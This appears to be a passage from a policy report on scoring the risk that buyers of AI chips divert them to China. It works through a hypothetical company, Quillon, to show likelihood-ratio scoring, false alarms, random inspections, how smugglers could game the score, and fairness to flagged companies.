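A ratio of 10 is worth 10 points, a ratio of 2 is worth 3, and a ratio of 1 is worth 0. The starting odds use the same scale, so odds of 1 to 49 become −16.9 points. A total of zero means diversion is as likely as not.

Officials have three pieces of evidence about Quillon. Its largest shareholder also owns part of a company on the Entity List. They think this is true of 16% of diverters and 4% of honest buyers, a ratio of 4. A newspaper has described a delivery from Quillon to Shenzhen and seen the contract. They guess that 10% of diverters and 2% of honest buyers are the subject of such a report, a ratio of 5. An inspector asked to see 20 servers, and the staff couldn't produce six of them. If 40% of diverters and 5% of honest buyers would fail this way, the ratio is 8.

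| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Points | Running total | Probability of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | −16.9 | −16.9 | 2% |
| Ownership link | 4 | +6.0 | −10.9 | 8% |
| Documented press report | 5 | +7.0 | −3.9 | 29% |
| Failed inspection | 8 | +9.0 | +5.1 | 77% |

None of the three would make diversion likely by itself. Even the failed inspection, on its own, would raise the probability only to 14%.

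Reassuring evidence has to subtract points, or the score can only rise. If 90% of honest buyers and half of diverters would pass an inspection, a pass subtracts 2.6 points. If a stricter inspection would still pass 90% of honest buyers but only 10% of diverters, a pass subtracts 9.5 points.

If a second newspaper repeats the first one's story and an official enters it as new evidence, the score rises by another 7 points and the probability jumps from 77% to 94%, even though the repeated story adds no new information. To prevent this, officials tag every item with its origin and cap the total points from each origin at the score of its strongest item. If the second newspaper spoke to the same broker but also saw a bank transfer, the transfer has a different origin and adds its own points.

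Even with the cap, adding points can still count overlapping evidence twice. It assumes that each item is equally strong evidence whether or not officials know about the others. But a reporter may have looked into Quillon because of its shareholder, and honest companies with such shareholders would attract reporters too. The article is then worth less than 7 points once officials have counted the shareholder. They can rarely measure how much less, so they should reduce the points when they suspect overlap and note why.

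Evidence should also lose points as it ages, because the score is about the past year. A simple rule is to halve an item's points each time a fixed period passes. If press reports have a half-life of two years and Quillon's alleged delivery took place two years ago, the article is worth 3.5 points and the probability falls from 77% to 59%. Age should be measured from the delivery, not from publication. The half-life should also depend on the type of evidence, since an inspection may be out of date within months, while an ownership link lasts until the shares change hands. Court evidence should have a long half-life, because charges tend to appear more than two years after a scheme begins and would otherwise lose much of their value by the time they appear. Evidence used to decide a penalty for a past shipment should not lose points with age.

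The last step is to connect the score to the ladder of decisions. If officials think that missing a diverter is four times as bad as wasting an inspection, they should inspect whenever the probability is above one in five. A request for records does less harm to an honest company, so they can set a lower threshold for it. A possible set of rules is:

| Points | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|
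| Below −13 | Under 5% | None, unless the company comes up in a random check |
| −13 to −6 | 5–20% | Ask suppliers and the electricity company for records |
| −6 to 0 | 20–50% | Carry out an end-use check |
| Above 0 | Over 50% | Prepare a file for a licence notice or an Entity List decision |

Quillon would have moved down one row with each piece of evidence. The table has no row for civil penalties or convictions. At 77%, Quillon's score looks high enough for a civil penalty, which requires a violation to be more likely than not. But a judge would ask which servers went to China and when, so officials would have to get the newspaper's contract and find the delivery records.

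The 77% is also only as reliable as the guesses behind it. With a base rate of 0.5% the same evidence gives 45%, and with 10% it gives 95%. If the officials set each of the three ratios twice as high as it should be, the 77% should have been 29%. These results support anything from "inspect again" to "prepare a listing", so a second inspection would be sensible before anyone does Quillon serious harm.

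### Why most flagged companies are honest

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when few companies are guilty. Suppose officials run a screening test on 1,000 buyers, of whom 20 divert chips. The test catches 80% of diverters and wrongly flags 10% of honest buyers:

| | Diverters | Honest buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
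| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged companies, or 14%, divert chips. An official who describes the test as "80% accurate" could easily mislead a minister into thinking that four out of five flagged companies divert chips.

The harm to the other 98 companies, which are honest, depends on what officials do after a flag. Answering a letter asking for records would take them a few hours, but a blacklist would cut off their supply of chips in order to stop 16 smugglers.

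Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching a few extra diverters. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of honest buyers instead of 10%, it would flag about 26 companies, 16 of them diverters. A second test can have a similar effect. If officials checked the 114 flagged companies with a different method that was as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 13 diverters and 10 honest companies would remain flagged. However, officials would then miss seven of the 20 diverters instead of four.

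The workload is also a problem. Each BIS officer at an embassy does about 135 checks a year on goods of every kind, so visiting 114 chip buyers would take most of one officer's year. CSIS warned that analysts were already finding more suspicious companies than the staff could inspect, and that making the analysts more productive would add to the number. It therefore proposed 48 more enforcement positions alongside the new software.

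### Points tables and risk matrices

Many organisations use a simpler method and give one point for each warning sign. A buyer that was incorporated in 2023, had received no advanced chips before October 2022, has no website and uses a virtual office would get four points. A buyer with a respectable history would get only one point if an inspector found dummy servers in its data centre. The first buyer would therefore be inspected again before the second, even though the dummy servers are stronger evidence of smuggling.

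Using likelihood ratios would reverse this order. The first two signs reflect the same fact, and the others are common among small honest firms. If each of the three separate facts has a ratio of 1.5, together they multiply the odds of smuggling by about 3.4. Dummy servers have so few innocent explanations that their ratio might be 50 or more.

Points tables can still be useful. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that adding up relevant factors with equal weights often predicts outcomes better than experts' intuition, so a checklist may improve on an official's hunch. Quillon's score is also a points table, and officials could round its entries to 6, 7 and 9 without losing anything important. Unlike a simple checklist, it gives strong evidence more points, counts each fact once and lets good news lower the total.

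A risk matrix is a grid with probability along one side and harm along the other, usually coloured green, yellow and red. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that, because these grids sort numbers into broad bands, they can give very different risks the same rating and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

Suppose a matrix rates a probability below 33% as low and one from 33% to 67% as medium, and rates anything from 100 to 1,000 diverted servers as medium harm. One buyer has a 34% chance of diverting 110 servers, which is medium on both scales. Another has a 32% chance of diverting 990, which is low on probability and medium on harm. The matrix ranks the first buyer as the bigger risk, even though the first would divert about 37 servers on average and the second about 317.

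Cox also found that a risk matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the more likely events are less harmful. Chip smuggling may well fit this pattern, because many small dealers probably divert a few servers each, while a few big cloud companies probably divert none but could divert thousands.

It's better to record the probability of diversion and the number of servers separately, and multiply them when setting priorities. If Quillon has a 77% chance of diverting 300 servers, the expected loss is about 230 servers. A cloud company with a 5% chance of diverting 10,000 has an expected loss of 500, so it may be worth inspecting first even though it is probably innocent. Expected loss is a poor basis for punishment, though, since the cloud company's size doesn't make it any guiltier.

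### Testing a score when most companies are never inspected

Officials should check a risk score against what buyers actually did, but this is hard because they mostly learn the truth only about companies they inspect. Suppose BIS scores 1,000 buyers, visits the 100 with the highest scores and finds 20 smugglers. It still can't tell how well the score works, because the 900 buyers nobody visited could include five smugglers or 100.

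A system that learns from such results can reinforce its own mistakes. Barath Harithas, a researcher at CSIS, proposed using machine-learning software to score shipments at each port by that port's history of evasion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Should Focus on Preapprovals, Not Blacklists, Researcher Says*. A port where officers searched hard in the past will have a longer record of evasion, so the software would send more officers there, and they would find more evasion.

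The remedy is to inspect some companies at random, whatever their score. If one inspection in ten is random, officials can compare what they find among high and low scorers and estimate the base rate of smuggling. Random selection also means that a smuggler with a perfect record on paper can't be sure of avoiding a visit.

Random checks have to cover many companies when smugglers are rare. Suppose officials inspect 60 of the 886 unflagged companies and find nothing. They can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of the group divert chips, which still allows for more than 40 diverters. After 300 clean inspections, the limit falls to about 1%, or nine diverters. BIS probably can't afford 300 random visits to chip buyers. It could make a cheaper request of randomly chosen buyers, such as returning a few named chips, and visit only the companies that don't comply.

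Harithas's report also proposes having freight companies tell BIS each month about consignments that haven't arrived within two to four weeks. This would give officials some information about buyers nobody had suspected.

The recorded outcomes may be wrong. A buyer who shows an inspector convincing replicas will appear in the data as honest, so the score will give too little weight to the warning signs that buyer showed. Megaspeed couldn't yet count as a success or a failure for any score, because the government has listed it but nobody has proved that it sent chips to China. Officials could still practise on the case by calculating what its score would have been in September 2024, using only the evidence they had that month and leaving out everything newspapers discovered later.

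With enough results, officials can also check whether their scores are calibrated. If only one in ten of the companies they scored between 20% and 40% turns out to divert chips, the ratios are too high or the officials are counting some evidence twice.

### How smugglers can game the score

Smugglers can read BIS's red flags too, and some signs are easy to change. A new company can buy a website, or its owner can take over a firm incorporated in 2015. If most diverters set up websites, a missing one will no longer suggest diversion and may even suggest a legitimate business, because only real small businesses will still lack one. Officials should therefore review the ratios regularly and rely more on signs that are hard to fake, such as the electricity a data centre uses.

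Fixed limits are also easy to exploit. A listed company that knows about the 50% test can take a 49% stake in a buyer and have a friend hold the rest. A score can still give points for the 49% stake. Smugglers may also be tempted to use the exemption for American-owned companies, and they know how to set up an American company. Prosecutors say the Janford group used one in Florida.

Rivals can plant stories about honest companies. The cap on items from one origin limits how much a planted story can raise a company's risk score, however many websites copy it.

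Keeping the weights secret would make the score harder to game, but exporters need to know what to look for. A reasonable compromise is to publish the warning signs and the method, and keep the exact weights and the choice of inspections confidential.

### Secret evidence

Some of the evidence is also secret. Earlier in 2024, BIS sent American companies letters naming nearly 700 foreign suppliers it considered risky. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) reports that a spokesperson declined to say why BIS hadn't published the list. A supplier on such a list may not know why American companies have stopped answering its emails.

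Officials may also count the same source twice without knowing it when an item is classified. An intelligence report on Quillon may rely on the same broker as the newspaper article, and an official who sees only the report's conclusion would give it full points. The agency that wrote the report could mark whether it shares a source with anything already in the file, without naming the source.

Officials could also keep two scores, one based on open evidence and one based on all the evidence. If Quillon scores 29% on the first and 85% on the second, whoever decides whether to list it can tell that the case depends on material Quillon will never see. That would be a good time to bring in a reviewer with a security clearance.

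### Nationality

Any score for smuggling into China should give some weight to Chinese connections, because smugglers need a buyer there and the law treats a company differently if its parent is in China. But a person's nationality is a much weaker sign than a shared address with a company on the Entity List, and officials can easily count it several times. A cloud company in Johor may have a director born in Shanghai, a sales manager who used to work in Shenzhen and a website mostly in Chinese. If each fact is given a likelihood ratio of 2, the company's odds of smuggling rise eightfold because its staff are Chinese. These facts should share one small, capped entry in the score.

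Past inspections can make the bias look like evidence. Suppose there are 500 buyers with Chinese links and 500 without, and 2% of each group divert chips. If inspectors visit 200 of the first group and 50 of the second, they will find about four smugglers in the first and one in the second. About 80% of the smugglers caught would then have Chinese links, even though the links made no difference. Officials should instead compare the share of inspections that find a smuggler, which would be about 2% in both groups. They should also check, ideally through random inspections, whether honest companies with Chinese links get flagged more often than other honest companies.

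### The company's answer

A company can often explain in a day facts that have puzzled officials for months. The red-flag rules already give it some chance to do so, because they require the exporter to ask about suspicious facts and weigh the reply. But the exporter wants to make a sale, and the answer may never reach BIS. When BIS sends a warning letter or prepares a listing, the company may hear nothing until the decision is public.

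Officials have a good reason to stay silent at first, because a smuggler who learns that inspectors are interested in his warehouse will empty it. This reason weakens after an inspection, since the company then knows that officials are interested. Before a decision that could ruin a company, BIS should normally tell it the main allegations and give it a couple of weeks to reply. If BIS thinks the servers are about to disappear, it can issue a temporary denial order and hear the company afterwards.

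A data centre's refusal to share information can count against it. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters must ask foreign data centres how they check their customers. In A&O Shearman's reading, a data centre that won't provide enough information raises a red flag that the exporter has to resolve. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rule as creating a presumption that the exporter knows about the forbidden use, which is much more serious. Some data centres may refuse because contracts or privacy laws forbid them to name customers. A refusal therefore probably deserves only a few points until officials know the reason.

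Suppose Quillon replies that the six missing servers had gone back to the manufacturer for repair. That claim alone should change little, because a smuggler would say the same. But Quillon also gives the serial numbers, and the manufacturer confirms that it received all six servers before the inspection. The failed inspection no longer counts as evidence of smuggling, and the probability drops from 77% to 29%. Quillon's shareholder and the press report still count against it, so it should expect another visit, but BIS no longer has grounds to prepare a listing.
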